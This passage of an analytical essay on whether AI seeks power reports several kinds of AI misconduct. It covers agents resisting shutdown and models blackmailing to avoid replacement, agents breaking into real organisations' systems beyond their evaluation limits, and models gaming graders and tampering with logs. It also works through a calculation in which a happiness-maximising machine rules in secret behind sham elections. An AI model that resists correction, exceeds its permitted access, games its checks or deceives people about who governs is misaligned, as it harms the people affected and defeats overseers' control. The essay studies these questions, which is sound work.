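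Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but they did not remove all resistance. The researchers at Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. They conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to detect a mild preference for survival. They see it as better evidence that agents may cause accidents than that agents have their own agenda.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Models trained heavily this way seemed to propose instrumental goals more often than models whose training relied on people's ratings. One model, given the goal of making money, proposed copying itself. But the models were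 different products with different histories, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to identifying a cause. It describes models trained in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

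### The break-ins of 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well the company's models could attack software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and shared their discoveries on a message board they had set up. They broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

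The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept trying to exploit Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

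METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had a way of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs.

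Some agents drifted from trying to pass their own tasks to collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group, which they called a swarm. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original exercise.

Other agents behaved more like subordinates than power-seekers. One hesitated to run code on a real company's systems because its instructions did not ask for that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some refused to join in, and some tried to stop the others from moving private data.

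After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from an invented company's network. Claude was told the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the secret.

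In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software on a public website, and 15 real computers ran it. Claude needed an account to publish it, and at one stage it tried several ways of getting money to meet the requirements for opening one. It looked for money because money would have helped with the exercise, even though nobody had given it a desire for money, much as Omohundro had predicted of his chess robot.

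In July Anthropic accepted that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. In September it largely withdrew this explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it received. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

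Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless about the consequences. In a simulated repeat of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. It is unlikely to have been seeking power, since it tried to quit first. OpenAI blames its own incident partly on impossible tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop.

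### A means to finish the job

Most of this behaviour makes sense as a means to an end. A model can't finish its maths problems after a shutdown, and it can't open an account without meeting the requirements. Anthropic had already noticed the tendency in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In an April 2026 risk report, the company called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to its tasks.

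One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the researchers' explanation of the resistance did not make it less worrying. Resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A sentence in the instructions can prevent it, but nobody could list every other harmful way to pursue a task in advance. The reader also expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

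One of the researchers replied by distinguishing models that resist shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their current task from models that have learned through training to preserve themselves whenever they can. The researcher thought the first kind was enough to explain the results, but did not rule out the second.

Both are largely right. The results don't reveal a general drive to survive, but Russell's coffee robot didn't need one to disable its switch. The models complied perfectly after finishing their work, and that result should worry anyone planning a happiness maximiser, because the work of maximising happiness is never finished.

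Means-end reasoning less easily explains why some models resorted to blackmail when the only threat was their own replacement. It also does not fully explain why some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their tasks and collected access for the swarm.

### Copying people, and stories about machines

Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about seizing power, rebelling against masters and trying to stay alive. Bengio has warned that systems trained to imitate people may also pick up their wish to survive. The training text also includes decades of science fiction in which machines revolt. A model that finds emails about its own shutdown may continue the story the way such stories usually do.

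Anthropic came to think that the blackmail originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, as Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also said that it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained fairly small language models from scratch on text with different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because the researchers chose the training documents, this is better evidence of a cause than studying finished products could provide.

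A model can also start talking like a fictional villain after training that has nothing to do with AI or power. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it open questions on other subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, and it sometimes said that AI should rule or enslave humans.

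The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed the user. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms people, and that in human writing an AI like that usually wants to rule the world.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before such training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This supports the idea that the training brings out existing patterns. It doesn't show that those patterns include an ambition, since the models wrote that AI should rule but nobody observed them acting on this.

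Anthropic found a similar spread of bad behaviour in November 2025, after an experimental model learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, most of the wider misbehaviour went away. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* said in its headline that AI had hidden dangerous intent 70% of the time. That figure came from a single experimental model, though a reader could easily take it to describe AI systems in general.

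Imitation of human writing could explain almost any behaviour, not only power-seeking, because that writing contains examples of nearly everything. In it, prime ministers resign, employees accept redundancy, and robots sacrifice themselves for their owners. Heylighen expects language models to absorb decent values through imitation, the same process that leads Bengio to worry about self-preservation. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires knowing which patterns its later training strengthens.

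A model that was only playing a part could still do harm. An agent that imitated a blackmailer while in charge of someone's real email could ruin a marriage.

### Aiming for high marks

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to aim for high scores. The program that scores its attempts, called the grader, usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims for high scores usually behaves like one that aims to do what the developers want. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want, or fails to reward something they do.

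*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated what a grader rewards from what a model's developers want. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

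| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Both versions came from the same training run, which makes this a better comparison than one between different products. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead pitted users against OpenAI's leaders, the models' choices changed comparatively little. The shift was therefore mainly towards the grader, rather than towards any authority the documents mentioned.

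The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, a hidden note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. The researchers chose such examples for clarity, so the rates are better evidence. These were also not the versions of o3 that the public used.

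OpenAI's agents did much the same in July. They kept attacking Hugging Face because of a false belief about the grader. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it.

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, the equation reduces to

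ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is a score for how strongly an attempt shows the trait, T is the average score, and ω is the factor by which one step of training multiplies the probability of that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the attempts that training makes more likely tend to show the trait more strongly.

Suppose a model takes more access than it needs in 20% of its attempts. If we score those attempts 1 and the rest 0, the average score, T, is 0.2. Extra access often helps the model complete a task, which earns a reward, so suppose one step of training multiplies the probability of these attempts by 1.4 and the probability of the others by 0.9. Their share rises to 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, so the change in T, ΔT, is 0.08. With the same relative advantage at each step, they would make up about 95% of attempts after ten steps, even though access itself was never rewarded.

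Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model that answered multiple-choice sums. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer, not for agreeing with the user. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the model later followed almost every wrong hint the researchers gave it.

They did not test for power-seeking, but the same process could produce the accident that Turner describes, because the reward that developers choose can have effects they did not intend.

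Training on varied tasks may particularly favour the habit of trying to please the grader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training consists of 1,000 rounds split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 100 rounds, while trying to please the grader can be rewarded in all 1,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded only once, but trying to please the grader can still be rewarded in every round. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking come to dominate the AI's behaviour, even if it is very rare at the start.

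*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work everywhere. This is awkward for developers because more variety is also the standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

A model whose goal is high marks has no direct reason to rule anyone, and under a good grader it might behave impeccably. But control over the grader would be extremely useful to it, as it would be to a machine that maximised survey answers. Some of OpenAI's agents made a clumsy attempt to gain such control when they tried to tamper with the logs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* outlines ways such motives might lead to people losing power to machines, though it describes its own analysis as speculative.

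A model could also seek high marks as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives the example of a model that decides to please its overseers now so that it can do what it wants later. The experiment with the promises can't distinguish such a model from one that values the marks themselves, since both do what they think the grader rewards.

### Telling the explanations apart

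These explanations make different predictions about what would change a model's behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task | Removing the conflict between the task and the shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run |
| Imitation | Changing what the training text contains about AI | Bad answers fell from 45% to 9% |
| High marks | Changing what the model believes the grader rewards | Broken promises fell from 87% to 9% |
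| Power for its own sake | None of these, if the model can still gain power | No clear case |

The evidence comes from different models doing different things, so support for one explanation doesn't count against the others. More than one can also apply to the same behaviour. A model might get the idea of blackmail from a novel, use it to finish a task, and do so more readily because similar tricks had earned rewards in training. A better experiment would make each change in turn to a single model with a single kind of misbehaviour.

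To test whether a model wants power for its own sake, researchers could offer it access that would improve neither its work on the task nor its score, and that takes a little time or effort to get. If the model kept seeking such access in many unrelated settings, its behaviour would be hard to explain in any other way. If it declined, the result would be reassuring only if the model did not suspect a test.

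That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI found that by the end of one training run, its researchers sometimes could not tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model can also spot a test but misjudge which answer the test rewards. It may then do something harmful because it thinks the examiners want it to.

Real incidents avoid some of these problems, but motives are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its account within two months. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers find out which motives drove the worst ones and how training produced them.

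None of these experiments or incidents shows that a model wants power for its own sake. The blackmail over replacement suggests a wish to survive, if it suggests any wish at all, and the models trained on insecure code only talked about ruling. The OpenAI agents that abandoned their tasks to collect access for the swarm come closest, but even they seem to have valued the access because it might be useful to the group. Still, people who start saving money for a purpose sometimes come to want money for itself, and a machine could come to want power in the same way. We would have much stronger evidence of such a desire if agents kept collecting access when they knew they had passed the test and had nothing else to do.

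## Would rule by a machine that makes people happy be oppression?

Suppose the town's engineers avoid all these failures, so their machine measures happiness correctly and hasn't rewired the residents or replaced them with other minds. The residents have friends, interesting work and good health. The machine makes the important decisions because it makes them better than anyone else could, and nobody can overrule it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about rulers who mean well. Whether the machine would oppress the town depends partly on what freedom is.

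### The kindly master

The example of the slaveholder who is too kind to give orders comes from ancient Rome, where modern republicans found their idea of freedom. Pettit told Persuasion that the Romans imagined this master as so gullible that his slave could easily outwit him. They still called the slave unfree, because he did everything with his master's permission. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) accordingly defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

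Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interfering in someone's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could sack a woman for her political opinions dominates her choice of what to say, even if he lets her say whatever she likes.

Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage their own affairs. He considers people free if law and custom protect these choices well enough for them to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

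The town's residents have no such protection from their machine. It could move them, separate them from their friends or take over their money, and no court could stop it. Its good intentions don't change this. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards, whose only job is to keep swimmers safe. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach.

Some critics object that this makes domination inescapable, since any group of neighbours could gang up on one of its members. Pettit replies that neighbours who might form a gang are not yet an agent with the power to interfere, so they create only a risk of domination. By the same reasoning, a machine that might gain control of the town does not dominate it yet. Once it had control and knew it, it would dominate the residents even if they never found out.

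### Would a guarantee of kindness help?

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligent machine as dogs do to their owners, and concludes that anyone who cares about freedom has a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a machine.

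Sparrow considers a machine that asks people what they want before it acts. He thinks this is not enough, because citizens ultimately keep a government in check by being able to overthrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example of power that stays in check. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back tomorrow. Like Bob, the machine would avoid dominating people only if they could take back its powers.

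Sparrow argues that even a machine certain never to want to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts anyone could build such a machine. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, since its idea of people's interests might be wrong.

The certain machine has a better defence than this, because republicans disagree about when power is arbitrary. Some think power is arbitrary unless the people it affects control it. Others think it is enough if rules or goals that everyone knows reliably constrain it. A happiness maximiser has a single goal that everyone could know, but that goal constrains the machine's results much more than its methods. People can learn from a law against theft what they may not do and what will happen if they do it, but a resident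 who knows that the machine maximises happiness still can't tell whether she will have her job next week.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. If God exists, he could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could resist or remove him, yet many people who value freedom hope he exists. Luck suggests that it may be acceptable for the right kind of agent to dominate us. He imagines a future in which decadent humans decide to wipe out alien civilisations to protect their luxuries. A machine that could never act against human interests would not stop them, but one that could overrule them would.

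The story makes a good case that some things are worse than domination. It gives little support to a happiness maximiser, though, because a machine that cared only about human happiness might help with the attack. Luck's ruler has to be morally good, not just good for humans. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be morally good, and people who had built the wrong kind could not correct their mistake.

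### Freedom as being left alone

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a simpler idea of freedom, in which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. A machine that built clinics, prevented wars and left people to live as they pleased would take away little of this freedom. If it also stopped muggers and bullies, people might be freer than ever.

Republican philosophers think that defining freedom as non-interference gives the wrong answer in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony that its imperial rulers mostly ignore. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. By this definition, independence has made them less free, which many people find hard to believe.

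A common reply is that people should want non-interference to be secure, and that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for this. Suppose an elected government has a 1 in 20 chance each year of seriously and unjustly interfering in a resident's life, while the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On this view, the residents are better off under the machine. Pettit agrees that people should worry more about interference the more likely it is, but he thinks being in someone's power is a separate complaint, however unlikely interference becomes. Republicans therefore want to reduce a master's power rather than make the master kinder.

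It is reasonable to care both about whether something has power over people and about how much it interferes in their lives. In a community where fair and well-known rules governed every detail of life, nobody would be subject to anyone's whims, but few people would want to live there. A machine that left people alone would be much better than one that chose their meals, even if both had the same power over them.

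Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, and he thinks Berlin broadly agrees. So a machine that steered people by misleading them, as some chatbots have learned to do, would make them less free whether freedom means non-interference or, as Pettit holds, non-domination.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny disagrees with Pettit about what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to being below another person in a hierarchy, and that only individual human beings can be above or below one another in this way. According to Pettit, Kolodny suggests that we inherited our distaste for inferiority from the pecking orders of other social animals. If so, evolution may explain both why people hate having a ruler and why some want to be one, and the hatred may be misplaced when the ruler is a machine.

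But the origin of a feeling doesn't determine whether it is justified. People presumably inherited their fear of falling too, and that fear is sensible. Kolodny himself accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable even when no person ranks above another.

### Using some people to make others happy

The machine has no interests of its own, so it cannot exploit people in the usual sense, but it could still sacrifice some of them for others, as it did with the 100 nurses. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation lists sixteen accounts, which don't all agree about such a case. Allen Buchanan's account includes harmfully using people "for the sake of one's own ends", and the town's happiness is the machine's end. Under Stephen Munzer's account, people are exploited if others benefit from using them as a tool and this seriously harms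 them. Here the machine uses the nurses, but the benefit goes to the residents.

The wider accounts have some merit. A factory manager on a fixed salary seems to exploit his workers if he underpays them to benefit distant shareholders, even though he gets nothing extra. The shareholders gain unfairly, as the other residents do in the town. If those residents know how the nurses live and are happy to keep enjoying the service, they may be the real exploiters, with the machine acting for them.

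An exploited worker, like the hiker who bought the water, can be better off because of the deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an hour's work is worth $10 to an employer, and the worker needs $2 to get by. At a wage of $3, both gain, but the employer gets $7 of the $8 total gain.

A happiness maximiser would split the $8 in whichever way produced the most happiness. That would usually help the worker, since an extra dollar means more to someone poor. But she would get the money only because she enjoyed it more than anyone else would, and the machine would cut her wage if that changed.

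### Contentment that the ruler produces

The machine could make the nurses happier without shortening their hours. If it taught them to take pride in their exhaustion, they would mind it less, and the town's total happiness would rise. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get.

The political theorist Jon Elster discussed wants that adjust to what people can get in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wants change without its noticing, whereas a Stoic might deliberately train himself to want less. Elster argued that satisfying wants that change in the fox's way does little to justify the arrangement that produced them.

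The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. He cited a 1944 survey from near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said so, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that people who have learned to expect very little may not complain, so their answers are a poor guide to how they are doing.

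Many disabled people report being about as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects when others dismiss these reports as mere adaptation. Outsiders who refused to believe that the town's residents were content could be making the same mistake.

Elster's work suggests checking whether people keep their preferences when they have a real alternative. If the residents could move to a nearby town that governed itself, and most of them stayed or came back, their contentment would be much better evidence in the machine's favour. But a machine that nobody can overrule also controls whether the other town exists and what people hear about it.

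### For their own good

Ruling people for their own good is called paternalism, and John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Real freedom, for Mill, meant "pursuing our own good in our own way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He allowed a passer-by to grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall in the river. If the bridge was only risky, Mill thought a man who knew the risk should be free to cross.

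One of Mill's reasons was that adults usually know their own interests best, which doesn't apply if a machine really does know better. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a perfect despot "of superhuman mental activity" managing everything for "a mentally passive people", and asked what sort of human beings would result.

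One of Mill's exceptions was for peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought a despot could legitimately rule if the aim was to improve them. He was involved in such rule himself, through his 35 years working for the East India Company. The same argument could be used to justify rule over everyone by a machine far more intelligent than any human. Mill at least expected the despot to prepare people to govern themselves, whereas a happiness maximiser would do so only if that made them happier.

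Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. The same reasoning counts against a vote to give a machine permanent control, and even more strongly, because the vote would also bind people not yet born.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows how bad paternalism could be even without malice. Robots arrive in a small American town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They offer householders a free trial and then persuade them to sign over their property. They do all the work better than people can, and a little girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. They also forbid almost every activity, because almost all of them are slightly dangerous.

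The robots operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, who designed them so that nobody could change their orders, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him, and afterwards he believes he only imagined inventing them. The hero, Underhill, tells the robots he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him too, and sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

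This is oppression, even though the robots gain nothing from it. They restrict people's lives severely and permanently, and the risks they prevent are far too small to justify it. But Williamson's robots put more weight on safety than a happiness maximiser would. If violin lessons made the girl happy, a happiness maximiser would let her have them.

### What is lost if nobody minds?

Utilitarians, who judge everything by how much wellbeing it produces, can build on that reply. The machine will let people run their own lives if doing so makes them happy. It will also take into account any happiness they lose because having a ruler makes them bored, anxious or servile. Underhill's misery would count as a failure by the machine's own standard.

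Suppose that people are still happier under the machine after it has allowed for all this. Then nobody misses the freedom they lack, and having it would make their lives feel worse overall. Self-government can also do great harm. If the town's council would make mistakes that killed ten children a year, and the machine would not, anyone who preferred the council would have to justify those deaths to the parents.

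Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, accepted this sort of conclusion cheerfully. In the 1780s he considered schools that would keep children under constant inspection. He imagined critics complaining that such schools would produce soldiers, monks or machines, and answered that "so they were but happy ones, I should not care".

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, thinks a benevolent AI could produce a better world even if people did not control it. But he wants it to consider the interests of animals and AIs too, and accepts that these might sometimes outweigh ours. His ideal ruler would therefore not maximise human happiness alone.

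Some evidence suggests that choice makes people happier. In the 1970s the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin encouraged one group of nursing-home residents to make small decisions, such as which plant to look after and which night to see a film. They told a comparison group that the staff would take care of everything. The first group became happier and more active, and 18 months later 15% of them had died, compared with 30% of the others. The study was small, so chance could explain much of the difference in deaths. But the residents seem to have benefited from very modest choices, even though the staff still ran the home.

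A happiness maximiser might therefore only need to make people feel in charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would get 70 units of happiness from their own decisions and 78 from the machine's, and that believing they govern themselves adds another 10.

| Arrangement | From decisions | From feeling in charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People govern themselves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| The machine rules openly | 78 | 0 | 78 |
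| The machine rules secretly | 78 | 10 | 88 |

The machine would rather let people govern themselves than rule them openly, as utilitarians predict. But it would do better still by ruling in secret. If people's happiness would fall to 40 when they found out, and the chance of this is r, secret rule has an expected value of

88(1 − r) + 40r = 88 − 48r

This is more than 80 whenever r is below 1/6. The machine would then hold elections and let people debate, but make sure that neither affected the outcome. It would protect real self-government only where it could not create a convincing enough fake.

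A determined utilitarian could reply that a perfect fake is as good as the real thing. Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), challenges this claim. The residents under secret rule are partly in such a machine, because they really do see their friends and climb mountains but only seem to govern themselves.

Nozick thought people want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He thought they also want contact with a reality that other people did not make up. If he was right about any of this, people can be happy and still have lost something important without noticing.

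### Are people just attached to the life they know?

Most people would refuse to enter the experience machine, but they may have reasons other than a love of reality. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives.

| What the students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
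|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality above almost everything, far more of them would have left, especially for a life in Monaco. De Brigard suggested that they prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in a 2014 study. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original question, 84% turned the machine down. He also told people about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. Both lives were equally familiar to him. When asked what would be best for the stranger from then on, 55% chose the machine.

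Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain part of the usual reaction. How much is unclear, because Weijers changed two things at once, and people may be more willing to gamble with a stranger's life than with their own. And 45% still chose reality for a man who had enjoyed it much less. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that only 29% of people would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant without cutting them off from the real world. This suggests many people want to be happier and object mainly to losing touch with reality.

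Status quo bias could also favour the machine, because people who had grown up under its rule would tend to prefer the life they knew. Their reluctance to give up that life would be as unreliable as our reluctance to accept it.

The experiments leave utilitarians with a difficulty too, because the claim that happiness is good rests on what seems valuable on reflection, just as the argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* does. A commenter makes this point in reply to *What if doing the most good = benevolent AI takeover and human extinction?*, a forum post that takes the utilitarian argument to its limit. If we trust our feeling that suffering is bad, we need a reason to ignore our feeling that other things matter too.

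### Must disempowerment be bad?

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three things AI might do to people. It might dominate them, which Bales defines more narrowly than Pettit does, as having illegitimate power over them. It might incapacitate them, so that they could no longer build good lives for themselves. Or it might disenfranchise humanity, leaving people with no influence over the future of civilisation.

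Bales mainly discusses AI systems whose goals don't include human flourishing. A happiness maximiser would be a mixed case. It would have good reason to provide food, homes and friendship, and to help people feel their lives were worthwhile. But it would disenfranchise them almost completely by making every decision that mattered.

Bales accepts that some disempowerment might be desirable, but does not try to settle when. He distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society from people losing democratic control. The dictator's subjects had no say before the machine arrived, so they would lose very little if it took over, and might gain a lot. Citizens of a large democracy would each lose only one vote among millions, but together they would lose the ability to change who governs them.

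He also gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. A happiness maximiser might have equally good intentions. But players can leave the team and a club can sack its coach, whereas the residents could not leave or remove the machine, even if they had once voted for it.

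The machine would dominate the town in any case, but whether it also oppressed the town would depend on how it used its power. It would not be oppressive if it overthrew a cruel dictator, kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. It would be oppressive if it forced nurses to work to exhaustion, or held sham elections to hide that it had taken away people's right to govern themselves. Many utilitarians would disagree about the elections, since they would not think it unjust to take away a right if everyone was happier without it.

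Even the best of these cases has a problem that gets worse over time. The dictator's former subjects might be grateful to the machine for the rest of their lives, but their grandchildren would have no more power to remove it than their grandparents had to remove the dictator.

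## Can an advanced AI be built without power among its goals?

A happiness maximiser does not have power as a final goal, but it may still take power as a means. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that remove the reason for taking power, or that keep people able to correct the machine. They call an AI that accepts correction corrigible. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for such an agent in 2015. It must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as it develops.

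### Guardrails

LeCun (2026) wants to build limits into the machine's objective. *World Models* describes a machine with a world model, a program that predicts the results of possible actions. The machine searches for a sequence of actions that will complete its task, while "guardrail objectives" keep it safe. To get from an office in New York to Paris, it would first plan broad steps, such as reaching the airport, then smaller ones, such as finding a taxi, with guardrails at both levels. LeCun advises researchers to use reinforcement learning only when planning fails to give the predicted result. That would remove one way for a machine to learn to aim for high rewards.

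LeCun's examples of guardrails in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* include general attitudes, such as empathy and subservience to humans. They also include very specific rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife.

A guardrail can be a cost or a constraint, and LeCun's slides use both terms. A large enough benefit can outweigh a cost, as a million units of happiness outweighed the penalty for disabling the off-switch. If the guardrail is a constraint, the machine must reject any plan that breaks it, however much happiness the plan would produce. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes breaking a hard-coded rule as a kind of "discomfort" that the machine tries to minimise, which makes the rule a cost. Constraints would be safer where engineers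 can state them precisely.

The main objection is that the list may be incomplete. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this problem from bad prediction. If the town's machine builds a factory that poisons the river, it may have predicted the poisoning but had no rule about rivers, or it may have had the rule but underestimated the pollution. A better world model would help only if the machine had the rule.

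The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write the guardrail for empathy. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he examines LeCun's 2022 proposal to give machines built-in drives, including hunger, curiosity and pleasure at seeing people happy. Hunger would give a machine a reason to secure its electricity supply in case people refused to recharge it. For empathy, Byrnes imagines engineers training a program to score video for signs of joy and praise. The machine could then get high scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

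Byrnes admits to guessing at the details of a very brief proposal, and LeCun may have something better in mind. But the example shows that engineers can't simply add "empathy" as a rule, because it raises a problem that Hibbard already had. LeCun also says in the 2022 paper that the built-in drives must be immutable, so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift. This would make a mistaken guardrail as permanent as a good one, and it fits badly with his assurance in the 2019 debate that people could add new terms when problems appeared.

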